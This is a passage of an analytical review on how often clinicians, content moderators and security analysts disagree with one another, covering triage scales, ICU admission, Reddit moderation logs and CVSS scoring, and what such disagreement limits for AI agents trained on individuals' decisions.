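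Pooling also mixes different statistics. Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted κ with and without weights, intraclass correlations, and ordinary correlations. Ordinary correlations, like the consistency versions of the intraclass correlation, don't count level noise. The Manchester meta-analysis reports a coefficient of 0.751, which it calls substantial, and an incidence of mistriage above 50%. Both can be true if the coefficient gives a lot of credit for near misses. A more recent review, *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026), notes that concerns about the system's reliability remain.

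### What weighting does to the figures

*Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* (Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi, 2015) shows how weighting changes κ for the same set of ratings. Five senior and five junior nurses at a hospital in Riyadh each triaged 160 written cases drawn from real visits. Agreement between the senior and junior nurses was κ = 0.632 without weights and κ = 0.770 with quadratic weights.

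Both calculations use the same answers from the nurses. On a five-level scale, quadratic weights penalize a one-level gap a sixteenth as much as a four-level gap, the largest possible, so a one-level gap gets about 94% of the credit for an exact match. The Malaysian paramedics disagreed on 45 of 262 patients under the ESI, always by one level. Lim and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.75, but κ calculated from their published table is 0.75 without weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights.

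Which figure is more useful depends on how a one-level difference affects the patient. On the Canadian scale, a level 2 patient should see a doctor within 15 minutes and a level 3 patient within 30. Ebrahimi and colleagues prefer the unweighted κ because a one-level error can endanger a critically ill patient. However, the unweighted κ is also flawed, because it treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 as no worse than one between levels 3 and 4.

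If the decision is ultimately yes or no, the most relevant figure is agreement at the cut-off. Deshayes and colleagues calculated this for their four-level scale, adapted from the South African Triage Scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for the four levels but 0.47 for urgent (red or orange) against non-urgent (yellow or green), which is the distinction triage exists to make. The confidence intervals overlap, and part of the drop occurs because near misses count as partial agreement only on the four-level scale.

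### Where on the scale clinicians disagree

In a study that Farrohknia and colleagues reviewed, Göransson and colleagues had 423 Swedish nurses rate 18 scenarios on the Canadian scale. As one would expect, the nurses agreed more about the sickest and healthiest patients than about those in between. Agreement was 85% at level 1, 65% at level 5, and between 32% and 40% at the three middle levels.

The nurses in Riyadh showed no such pattern. Their agreement was highest at level 3 (61%) and lowest at level 1 (52%). (These percentages are too low to be consistent with an unweighted κ of 0.632, so they presumably measure something stricter than agreement between two nurses.) Alquraini and colleagues suggest that the department's layout may explain the low agreement at level 1. Patients at levels 1 and 2 all go to the same critical care area, where doctors see them almost immediately, so nurses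 have little reason to choose carefully between the two levels.

In Malaysia, 24 of the 45 disagreements were between levels 3 and 4, but those levels also contained most of the patients.

The type of case may affect agreement more than its level does. The Swedish ambulance nurses agreed completely on three of the 30 cases, but their ratings of nine others covered all four levels. They tended to agree when the patient's vital signs were clearly abnormal and to disagree when the symptoms were vague and the vital signs nearly normal.

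The nurses' scale works in steps, so it is possible to see where they disagreed. A nurse first adds up a score from the vital signs, then checks a list of warning signs that can move the patient to a higher level, and may finally raise the level on her own judgment. In one case, all 34 nurses got a green score from the vital signs. Sixteen then decided that a listed warning sign applied, which made the patient orange, and the other 18 left the patient at green. Even a model that predicted this split exactly could match a randomly chosen nurse at most 53% of the time on that case, by answering green.

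Most of the disagreement was already present after the nurses had followed the protocol's steps, before they raised any levels at their own discretion. They made such changes in about 20% of their ratings, but leaving them out increased alpha only from 0.60 to 0.62.

A triage scale can predict outcomes even when raters agree only moderately on levels. Farrohknia and colleagues also reviewed a study by Dent and colleagues of 42,778 patients triaged on the Australian scale, in which the in-hospital death rate fell steadily from 16% at level 1 to 0.1% at level 5. These figures aren't adjusted for age, which strongly predicts death, so some of the difference between levels may be due to age rather than the nurses' skill.

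### Severity and threshold in Venice

Two nurses can give different answers because they judge a patient's condition differently, or because they judge it the same way but have different thresholds for acting. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes at the emergency call centre in Venice, in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*.

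Nurses there assign each call a white, green, yellow or red code. Ambulances travel urgently, with emergency devices, only for yellow and red codes, so the study treated the decision as a yes or no on whether a call deserves at least a yellow code. In the model, each nurse forms an impression of how clearly the call deserves one, on a scale from 0 to 1. She answers yes if that impression exceeds her own threshold, which stays the same from call to call.

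Suppose two nurses both rate a call at 0.6, but one has a threshold of 0.3 for sending an urgent ambulance and the other has a threshold of 0.7. Only the first nurse sends one. Vicovaro and colleagues call this a spurious disagreement, because the nurses agree about the patient. If one nurse rates the call at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, they have a true disagreement. Agreement can also be spurious. Nurses who rate a call at 0.3 and 0.7 will both send an urgent ambulance if their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

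"Spurious" is a slightly unfortunate word for disagreement caused by different thresholds, since the patient still gets an urgent ambulance from one nurse and not from the other. *Noise* calls differences in threshold "level noise". True disagreement combines what the book calls "pattern noise" and "occasion noise".

The study used 15 recorded calls, which averaged about a minute and a half and were chosen to cover the whole range of urgency. Two senior nurses, the centre's authorities on the protocol, rated each call from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Then 21 nurses listened to the calls and gave each one a colour.

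A yes or no answer gives little information about how severe a nurse thought a call was, so the model also uses the experts' ratings. It starts by assuming that her impression of each call is close to the experts' average rating, and departs from this when her answers don't fit. If she says no to nearly everything the experts rated below 7 and yes to nearly everything above, the model estimates her threshold at about 0.7 and keeps its estimates of her impressions close to the experts' ratings. If no cut-off separates her answers well, the model estimates that her impressions of some calls differ from the experts' ratings.

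The nurses' average threshold was 0.53, close to the experts' threshold, which is 0.5 by definition. Three nurses' thresholds were above 0.70 and one nurse's was below 0.30. Vicovaro and colleagues then recalculated every answer as if all the nurses had a threshold of 0.5. After this adjustment, the mean κ was 0.47 between nurses and 0.61 between nurses and experts. Without the three nurses who agreed least with the experts, the mean κ between nurses rose to 0.55.

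Much disagreement remained even with the thresholds equalized. The published results for each call imply that two nurses would agree on about 74% of the adjusted answers. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen nurse on about 83%, a sizeable advantage over a second nurse.

For some nurses, though, the threshold explained most of the disagreement with the experts. Nurse 3's raw answers agreed with the experts' at a κ of only 0.348, and adjusting for her high threshold raised this to 0.732. The five nurses who agreed least with the experts after adjustment had thresholds between 0.44 and 0.60, so general caution or laxity did not explain their disagreement. Vicovaro and colleagues recommend training on thresholds for nurses like nurse 3 and training on specific kinds of call for the five.

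The same distinction matters for an AI agent that learns from one operator. An agent that copied nurse 3 perfectly would send too few urgent ambulances by the experts' standard, but moving a single cut-off might correct most of that error. An agent that copied one of the other five could not be corrected as simply.

The best evidence that the thresholds are real comes from the nurses' actual calls. A nurse's threshold in the experiment correlated at 0.58 with the share of her calls that she coded white or green throughout 2019. With 21 nurses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The nurses might also have received somewhat different calls, although they all worked in the same centre and Vicovaro and colleagues consider the mix similar.

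The adjusted κ values deserve less confidence. All the nurses' impressions start from the same expert ratings, which pulls them towards the experts and each other. The values of 0.47 and 0.61 may therefore overstate how much the nurses agree about severity. Fifteen answers is also a small number for estimating one person's threshold.

The reference label is the opinion of two experts. Their ratings correlated at 0.87, but on one call their average was 5 out of 10, just below the threshold for an urgent ambulance, while 71% of the nurses (after adjustment) would have sent one. If one expert had rated the call a point or two higher, most of the nurses would have matched the reference label.

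In other calls, the reason for the nurses' disagreement is easier to guess. In one, an 82-year-old woman with a history of heart disease reported an irregular heartbeat and pain all over. The experts rated the call 8, but a third of the nurses would not have sent an urgent ambulance, perhaps because she made the call herself and spoke in a loud, clear voice.

Thresholds appear to have played a smaller role in the Swedish ambulance data. Deshayes and colleagues fitted a model of how likely each nurse was to rate each case as urgent. On the model's scale, the variance between cases was 7.84, while the variance in nurses' general readiness to say "urgent" was only 0.25. By the usual calculation for such models, cases account for about 69% of the total variation, nurses' readiness for about 2%, and everything else for about 29%. Correcting each nurse's threshold would therefore have done little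 to improve agreement in this group.

### Decisions to escalate

Triage nurses have a protocol, but doctors deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care often have much less guidance, and measured agreement among them is much lower.

In *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, Dahine, Mardini and Jayaraman (2016) gave written descriptions of five real patients from Montreal hospitals to 21 intensivists (intensive-care doctors) and 22 internists (doctors who look after patients on the general wards). In these hospitals, the internist asks for an intensive-care consultation and the intensivist decides whether to admit the patient. Every doctor was asked about both decisions.

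| | Intensivists: yes | Intensivists: κ | Internists: yes | Internists: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have asked for the consultation | 61% | 0.21 | 62% | 0.28 |
| Would have accepted the patient | 77% | 0.02 | 74% | 0.07 |

The two specialties looked almost identical on average, but doctors within each specialty agreed little better than chance about which patients to accept. If intensivists accept 77% of patients, two of them will agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and a κ of 0.02 means that their actual agreement was barely higher. A model that accepted every patient would agree with a randomly chosen intensivist 77% of the time.

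The choice of cases probably exaggerates the disagreement. All five patients had been admitted to intensive care, and κ would almost certainly have been higher if the set had included a few obvious refusals. The researchers also told doctors to answer yes only if they were more than 70% certain, and doctors may have applied that instruction differently.

Because the cases were real, Dahine and colleagues could also check the doctors' predictions against what happened. Intensivists were right about whether a patient would survive intensive care 61% of the time, and internists 53%. The share of correct predictions about intensive-care or hospital survival ranged from 35% to 100% across individual cases. If doctors admit patients according to expected benefit, uncertainty about who will survive could account for some of the disagreement. Values may account for more of it. Internists favoured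 ruling out resuscitation in 47% of their answers and intensivists in 25%, although the two groups' average predictions were similar.

da Silva and Araújo (2026), in *Discrepancies in intensive care unit triage decisions for patients with advanced cancer*, got a similar result from a larger group. They asked 111 Brazilian doctors to give ten patients an intensive-care priority from 1 to 5, and Fleiss' κ was 0.215. This figure gives no credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with the weighted values for triage scales. But some of the disagreement was about whether to admit at all. For a patient with metastatic breast cancer who was receiving only supportive care, 48% of intensivists considered admission inappropriate, as did 22% of cancer and blood specialists. Only about a quarter of the invited doctors took part, and just 21 of them were cancer or blood specialists.

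Doctors in real consultations can also differ over the reasons for a decision. In *Physicians’ Views and Agreement about Patient- and Context-Related Factors*, the internist and the intensivist involved in each of 201 consultations rated how much 13 factors had mattered, such as the patient's other illnesses and preferences. Agreement (κ) ranged from 0.02 to 0.34. These ratings don't measure disagreement about admission, because two doctors can reach the same decision for different reasons. But they do suggest that agents each trained on a different doctor's decisions could learn different priorities.

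Some escalation decisions produce much better agreement. *Development and Feasibility Study of a Triage Tool for Early Referral* tested a tool for deciding which patients with chronic back and leg pain to refer early for spinal cord stimulation, an implanted treatment. Four specialists agreed on 93% of ratings, with a κ of 0.79. Agreement was 0.84 to 0.95 among the two pain specialists and the specialist nurse, but only 0.66 to 0.70 between them and the neurosurgeon. This looks like an idiosyncrasy in how the neurosurgeon judged patients, although the neurosurgeon may just have been less consistent than the others.

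### Self-agreement, experience and training

The referral study is unusual in having repeat ratings. Raters agreed with their own earlier ratings 96% of the time (κ = 0.89) and with each other 93% of the time (κ = 0.79). If the raters weren't remembering their earlier answers, a model could match one of them on at most 96% to 98% of such cases.

Triage researchers have mostly not measured how consistently a rater scores the same case twice. All 13 studies in the review by Ebrahimi and colleagues measured agreement between raters, not self-agreement. Alquraini and colleagues report an "intra-rater" κ of 0.871, but their 1,600 ratings came from ten nurses who each rated 160 cases once, so nobody can have rated a case twice. The figure may describe agreement within the senior and junior groups. Without data on self-agreement, we don't know how much of the disagreement between triage nurses is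 stable enough for an agent to learn.

Experience and qualifications seem to improve agreement between raters less than one might hope, but the studies often measure something slightly different from agreement. Deshayes and colleagues found no link between nurses' experience or specialist education and how often they rated patients as urgent, but experienced nurses could still agree with each other more. da Silva and Araújo measured agreement itself and found no connection with age, religion or training in palliative care.

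Mirhaghi and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency Severity index*, report a κ of 0.81 among experts using the ESI, 0.54 among nurses and 0.45 among physicians. Practice with the scale or the way researchers choose experts could explain the gap. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that experts who run a study tend to pick physicians who resemble themselves.

The evidence on training is mostly indirect. The 71 nurses who scored trauma patients for Zhang and colleagues had taken a 19-hour course and agreed closely, but the study had no untrained comparison group. The Malaysian paramedics had only four hours of ESI training, and their agreement was 0.75. That was not far below their 0.81 on a three-level scale that their department had used for decades. Raters have fewer ways to disagree on a three-level scale, so the new scale may have been about as reliable as the old one.

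Clearer protocols may also help. Mirhaghi and colleagues report that clinicians made more correct triage decisions after the ESI's introduction. Ebrahimi and colleagues and Pishbin and colleagues find that agreement has risen over the years, which could reflect better versions of the scales, more practice, or changes in how researchers run the studies. For intensive care, Dahine and colleagues suggest that the lack of fixed admission rules may explain the disagreement they found. But the Brazilian doctors had published priority levels to apply, and their κ was still only 0.215.

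## Moderation logs and repeat labelling of online content

Researchers can study disagreement about online content by searching moderation logs for reversed decisions or by asking several people to label the same posts, as in the triage studies. When one moderator on a site such as Reddit undoes another's decision, the software logs both actions. Logs contain real decisions by people who know the community, but a disagreement appears only if a second moderator looks at the case. In a labelling study, everyone judges each post, but usually without the surrounding conversation or the author's history, and mistakes have no consequences.

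### Reversals in Reddit's logs

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities. Each entry recorded an approval or a removal, and together they covered the five years to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most discussed politics or other controversial subjects, so disputes may be more common there than on Reddit as a whole.

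A comment counted as disputed if at least two moderators had acted on it and had taken different actions. Moderators included bots, which took 44% of all actions. The researchers treated the last action as the correct one. If a moderator removed a comment and later restored it, and no other moderator acted on it, that didn't count as a dispute, so the study does not measure how often moderators agree with themselves.

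Alipour and colleagues conclude that moderators dispute about one case in seven. They calculated this figure, 13.54%, as a share of log entries (578,251 of 4,272,178) rather than comments, and a disputed comment has at least two entries. If the 578,251 are entries, as the paper's wording suggests, moderators disputed at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or about one in thirteen.

It is also unclear how many of these disputes were between people. Alipour and colleagues report that 46% of the disputed total involved at least one bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures can't both be shares of the same total. If the first is a share of entries and the second a share of comments, disputes between humans alone would need to average at least 27 entries each, which is hard to believe. Purely human disputes affected at most about 4% of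 comments if the first figure is right, and at most about 0.6% if the second is.

Most disputes that began with a bot seem to be cases of humans correcting a crude tool. The bot's first action was a removal in 95% of these disputes, and a human usually restored the comment. One filter, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren". Reversals like this are very weak evidence about whether people disagree with each other.

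Logs can overstate human disagreement too. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If one moderator takes down a thread to let an argument calm down and another later restores it, every comment in it could count as disputed, although both moderators may have agreed with both decisions. The second moderator may also know something that the first didn't, such as the author's explanation.

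The bigger problem is probably that most comments never get a second look. Suppose two moderators would disagree about 20% of comments, but a second moderator checks only one comment in ten. If those checks are random, the log will show disputes on 2% of comments. In practice, the checks aren't random, because complaints draw moderators to contested cases. A moderator who disagrees with a colleague may also let the decision stand to keep the peace. We can't tell from the log alone how large these effects are.

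### What moderators disputed

Moderators and bots left a usable reason for about 594,000 comments. Alipour and colleagues excluded reviews of whole threads and compared the reasons in disputed and undisputed cases. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Disputed cases also more often involved hate speech (9%), harassment (7%) and brigading (8%), in which users of one community descend on another to manipulate its discussions. Formatting violations made up about 11% of undisputed cases, and moderators rarely disputed spam.

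This makes sense, because anyone can check whether a title is too long, but a moderator has to guess what the author intended to identify trolling. Some of the pattern may come from the bots, though, because a bad list of banned words will produce many disputes about "hate speech" even if people agree about every comment.

The researchers trained a text model to predict the final decision, to see how much a comment's wording mattered. The text helped less in disputes between humans than in undisputed human decisions, and it helped more when a human had overruled a bot. Alipour and colleagues conclude that human disputes are inherently harder to settle. That may be true, but the method would make them look harder anyway. If one moderator removes a comment and another approves it, any prediction will match one of them, and nothing in the text shows which moderator acted last.

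The same problem affects the test of six language models, which averages the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove". The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputed ones, compared with about 0.50 for a coin toss.

Alipour and colleagues also compared the moderators' experience in 11,587 pairs of contradictory human decisions. On average, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer. The researchers describe this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It could equally reflect rank, if junior moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones whatever the merits of the case. And 51 days isn't much in a group where some people had been moderating since 2012. An AI agent trained on final decisions would learn the views of the moderators who tend to make them, whose judgment may not be the best on the team.

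### Asking moderators directly

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a tool that sends likely disputes to a panel, reports finding only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree. In both, moderators judged comments from a large discussion subreddit.

In *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, Lucas (2019) collected science forum moderators' decisions and their reasons for removing comments. In a related paper that year, Lucas and two co-authors found that moderators disagreed on 23% of the 222 comments that two of them had judged (κ = 0.46).

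The other is *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), which was mainly a survey of 798 users of a debating community. The researchers first ran a pilot with the community's moderators to check that the survey gave enough context for each comment. *Venire* reports that the moderators disagreed on 13% of 134 comments, although its introduction gives the figure as 16%.

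Because the samples are small, sampling error alone could put the true rates anywhere from about 17% to 29% in the first study and from 8% to 20% in the second. The debating community may also be unusually well run, since the researchers approached 20 communities and most of the moderators were uncomfortable sharing private logs.

Even so, both rates are well above the 4% or less of comments on which human moderators disagreed in the Reddit logs. The comparison is rough, because the communities differed and the surveyed comments may have been harder than average, but it suggests that moderation logs miss most disagreements between moderators.

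With 23% disagreement, the majority-share limit on a model's agreement with a randomly chosen moderator is between 77% and 87%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comments. With 13% disagreement, it is between 87% and 93%.

In both studies, the moderators' answers differed more from what had happened to the comments, by 26% in one and 28% in the other. The original moderator may have seen more of the conversation. Some comments may also have stayed up only because no moderator ever reviewed them.

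People disagree less when they review a decision someone else has already made. Koshy and colleagues describe a study of the technology site Slashdot, where moderators rated 92% of other moderators' decisions "fair". A reviewer can think a decision is fair even if she would not have made it herself, so this figure is weak evidence of how often two moderators would independently choose the same action.

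### Agreement with and without written rules

The most direct evidence on the effect of written rules comes from Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 of these posts from users, mostly about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict of May 2021. Ten Arab crowd workers, who did not know the posts came from Facebook, judged each one. They first checked it against a translated list of Facebook's community standards and marked any violations, then said whether they personally thought it should be removed.

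| | Violates the written standards? | Should be removed, in your opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Fleiss' κ | 0.522 | 0.366 |
| Agreement between two random raters (worked out from the rows above) | 77% | 74% |
| Posts on which all ten said yes | 10% | 1.3% |
| Posts on which all ten said no | 28% | 35% |
| Posts that split the raters 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4 | 15% | 22% |

κ rose by 0.16 under the written standards, but two random raters agreed only about three percentage points more often. Much of the difference in κ comes from chance agreement, which was higher on the opinion question because the raters said "no" more often. The standards did help. They reduced the number of closely split posts and produced many more unanimous findings of a violation. But 77% agreement still means that two raters with the same list of rules disagreed about nearly one post in four.

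The raters gave their own opinions just after applying the standards, which could have hidden some of the standards' effect. A separate group that had never seen the standards might have disagreed more. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 80% on test posts with obvious answers under the standards, which would tend to raise agreement in applying them.

The raters sometimes agreed with each other but not with the platform. None of the ten found any violation in 28% of the posts, all of which Facebook had deleted. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook's standards prohibited praise for people involved in terrorist activity, and Magdy and colleagues suggest that the company read the post as praise while the raters saw it as common decency. Users chose which posts to submit, so the sample doesn't show how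 often Facebook gets such cases wrong. The study also had no non-Arab raters for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap is cultural or would appear among Facebook users in general.

Training and a more detailed protocol don't necessarily produce much higher agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers classified 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. The sample covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, with three annotators for each. Fleiss' κ was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

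Each sample had only three annotators, and one unusual annotator can change κ considerably, so these figures don't establish that Turkish speakers agree more about hate speech than Spanish speakers do. κ varied even between two of the English samples, from 0.42 for English tweets in general to 0.64 for tweets from the United States. The overall κ is also a poor measure of agreement about hate speech in particular, because only about 0.3% of tweets were hateful and most of the disagreement was probably between "offensive" and "neutral".

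Tonneau and colleagues settled most disagreements by majority vote. The paper's first author then checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where he thought it necessary. This makes the labels more consistent across languages, but it also means one person's reading of the policy shaped the final labels in every language.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Two of the co-authors labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and reached a κ of 0.813. They had first labelled 100 posts, discussed every disagreement and written a codebook with rules for difficult cases. The result shows how closely two colleagues can agree when they work out their differences in advance, which involves more preparation than being handed a policy.

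The average also includes 1,000 posts from verified organizations, on which the raters never disagreed. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, they disagreed 163 times. On 1,000 random posts, they disagreed 31 times, which is more than the number of those 1,000 posts that ended up with an "unsafe" label (27). Most of the disagreements across the dataset were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky uses human moderators for these categories and largely automates moderation of nudity, graphic violence and self-harm.

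People can support a rule and still disagree about how to apply it. In the debating community, more than 70% of the surveyed users supported four of the five rules. But the estimated correlation between users' opinions about particular comments and the moderators' decisions was only about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was only slightly higher when users tried to predict the moderators' decisions, so the gap arose partly because users often didn't know how the moderators interpreted the rules. An AI agent given only the written policy would lack the same information.

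### Do political groups judge differently?

Some of the remaining disagreement could reflect differences between groups of raters. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked American crowd workers whether comments on cable-news videos were offensive. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six Republicans, six Democrats and six Independents. The researchers compared the three groups' majority answers using Cohen's κ.

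| Groups compared | General comments | Comments mentioning abortion | Comments mentioning guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The abortion results seem to reflect a real political difference. Republicans and Independents agreed with each other about as well as they did on general comments, while Democrats agreed with neither. The gun results are harder to explain this way, because no two groups agreed at all. A majority vote among six or seven people can be unreliable, and κ can be low when nearly all the answers are the same.

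The published κ values don't include a comparison between two separate panels of Democrats, or two of Republicans, so we can't attribute any of these values to politics. If two Democratic panels also had a κ of about 0.4 on general comments, party would explain little of the disagreement there.

The workers also predicted what members of the other groups would find offensive, which the researchers call vicarious offense. Republicans were the worst at predicting the others, and the others were worst at predicting Republicans, but the differences were small. For general comments, agreement with Democrats' actual answers was κ = 0.38 for Republicans' predictions and 0.46 for Independents' predictions.

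Groups can agree about what offends a third group and be wrong. Independents' and Republicans' predictions of what Democrats would find offensive in the abortion comments agreed at 0.57, but their agreement with what Democrats actually said was 0.00 and −0.05. A moderation team with no Democrats could therefore look consistent when judging what would offend Democrats, even though its judgments hardly matched what Democrats find offensive.

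These κ values measure agreement about what is offensive, not about what to remove. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the general comments that their own group had found offensive, and Independents 17%. Moderators may also leave up comments they find offensive, so two moderators with different politics could agree more about removals than the κ values suggest. If their decisions do differ on a subject such as abortion, an agent trained on one moderator's decisions could learn that moderator's politics along with the community's rules.

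### Paid moderators, appeals and reversals

The moderators in the Reddit studies were volunteers, and most of the labelling studies used crowd workers, trained annotators or the researchers themselves. None of these studies had two paid platform moderators judge the same posts independently.

Records of which posts a platform removed or labelled are a poor substitute for repeat labelling. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later, and that removal had no detectable relation to how strongly the annotators agreed that a tweet was hateful. Twitter's moderators may never have seen most of the tweets, so these findings don't show that they disagreed with the annotators. On Bluesky, researchers judged 84% of the already labelled posts to be unsafe, but software had applied many of the labels. Majumdar and colleagues note that Bluesky doesn't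 publish the rules its human moderators follow, so outsiders can't check how consistently the moderators apply them.

Appeals provide a second judgment on a decision, but only for a very selective set of cases. About two thirds of the people who gave Magdy and colleagues their deleted posts had appealed. Only 16 of those who appealed, about 5%, got the restriction on their account lifted. People whose appeals had succeeded may have been less likely to answer a survey about deleted posts, so the true success rate could be higher. The low rate also doesn't show that Facebook's reviewers agreed with each other, since the users said Facebook had ignored some appeals.

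Large platforms publish counts of appeals and reversals, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, publishes its rulings. A reversal rate from these sources would have the same problems as the Reddit logs, because users choose which decisions to appeal, the reviewer may know what the first decision was, and that decision may have come from software. A platform could measure its moderators' disagreement more directly by sending a random sample of posts to two of them without telling either about the other.

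## Scoring exercises in security and incident response

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. Its software produces alerts, many of them false, and an analyst decides whether each one is real. If it is, someone decides how severe the incident is, whom to wake, and whether to declare an emergency, which usually pulls senior people away from other work. There is much less evidence on how often people agree about these decisions than there is for clinical triage.

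The larger experiments concern a slower judgment, how severe a newly discovered software flaw is. Most organizations that rate flaws use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, called fields, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical. Teams often use these categories to decide how soon to install a fix.

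### One flaw, two scores

Suppose two analysts score a flaw in a Cisco administration tool. An attacker logged in as an administrator can read, change or delete data by sending commands that the tool's database should reject (an SQL injection).

Four fields describe how easy the attack is, and each answer has a weight. The attacker can work over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs administrator privileges (0.27) and doesn't need anyone else to click on anything (0.85).

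Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.23

Three fields describe the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Both analysts rate all three "high", and each "high" rating has a weight of 0.56.

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

The sum is 7.11, which CVSS rounds up to 7.2, a high score.

That assumes both analysts choose "unchanged" for the last field, Scope, which records whether the attack can harm anything outside the flawed component's security boundary. One analyst might decide that the attacker reaches only the tool's own data, while the other might count the database as a separate component and mark the scope as changed. For a changed scope, the weight for administrator privileges rises to 0.50, a different formula puts the impact at 6.05, and CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is just over 9.0, which rounds up to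 9.1. The analysts agree on seven of the eight fields, but the second analyst's score makes the flaw critical.

### What 196 practitioners did

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to each score four flaws from a set of eight that included this one. The participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. On the Cisco flaw, around 60% answered that the scope was unchanged and 40% that it had changed.

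The split was about the same on all five flaws for which the researchers examined Scope, even though the official guidance points to "changed" for two and "unchanged" for three. The answers therefore depended very little on the flaw. One participant wrote of Scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." But habit may explain some of the split, since another participant had never scored any flaw as a scope change.

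A disputed field affects the score more for some flaws than for others. The table shows the effect on the score of changing only that field while the rest keep their published reference values.

| Flaw | Disputed question | Approximate split | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the Cisco tool | Scope unchanged or changed? | 60/40 | 7.2 high, 9.1 critical |
| Banking apps that don't verify servers' certificates | Attack from any network or only a nearby one? | 60/30 | 7.4 high, 6.8 medium |
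| Malicious code in a web link | Must a user act? (yes/no) | 76/24 | 6.1 medium, 7.2 high |
| Malicious code stored on a website | Must a user act? (yes/no) | 58/42 | 5.4 medium, 6.4 medium |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Local or network attack? | 60/40 | 7.8 high, 8.8 high |
| Malicious image in Google Chrome | Network or local attack? | 70/30 | 8.8 high, 7.8 high |

Three of the six disputes change the flaw's band, and the other three make no difference to a team that looks only at the band.

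The study's measure of agreement, Finn's coefficient, doesn't show which disputes affect the severity band. It compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random choice would give. The coefficient was 0.75 for the banking apps and 0.33 for Chrome, although opinion was no less divided on the banking apps. It was lower for Chrome because that dispute was between "any network" and "local", which are two steps apart on CVSS's scale, while the banking-app dispute was between the neighbouring options "any network" and "nearby network". Yet only the banking-app dispute changes the severity band.

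The figures overstate disagreement about ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues chose fields that experts had said cause arguments. A practitioner's score is also often not final at work, since colleagues always or often review the scores of 55% of the participants.

### The same people nine months later

In a follow-up survey, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band the second time. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, with 27 going up and 24 going down, so the group had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient.

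The inconsistency seems to be common among people who do this work, rather than limited to a few careless ones. If everyone were equally likely to change their rating of a given flaw, about 68% would change at least one of two ratings, and about 68% did. This is weak evidence, because there were only two ratings per person.

Thirteen of 32 people changed the severity band they gave to the flaw with malicious code stored on a website. Each of them must have departed from the reference answers at least once on something other than Scope or whether a user must act, perhaps on how much damage they expected. When the other fields match the reference answers, every combination of answers to those two questions gives a medium score.

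If the repeat ratings are independent, self-agreement of 57% means even a perfect model of each participant could predict that person's next severity band at most about 75% of the time. The limit is probably higher for ordinary flaws, because the researchers picked two of the four repeated flaws for their low agreement in the first survey. Some participants may also have learned something in the nine months between ratings that justified a new answer.

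### Students and professionals

Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to how often Wunder's participants gave the documented answers. Those who said they consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared 35 computing students with no security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. After a short seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from brief written descriptions. An answer counted as an error if it differed from that of the expert group that maintains CVSS.

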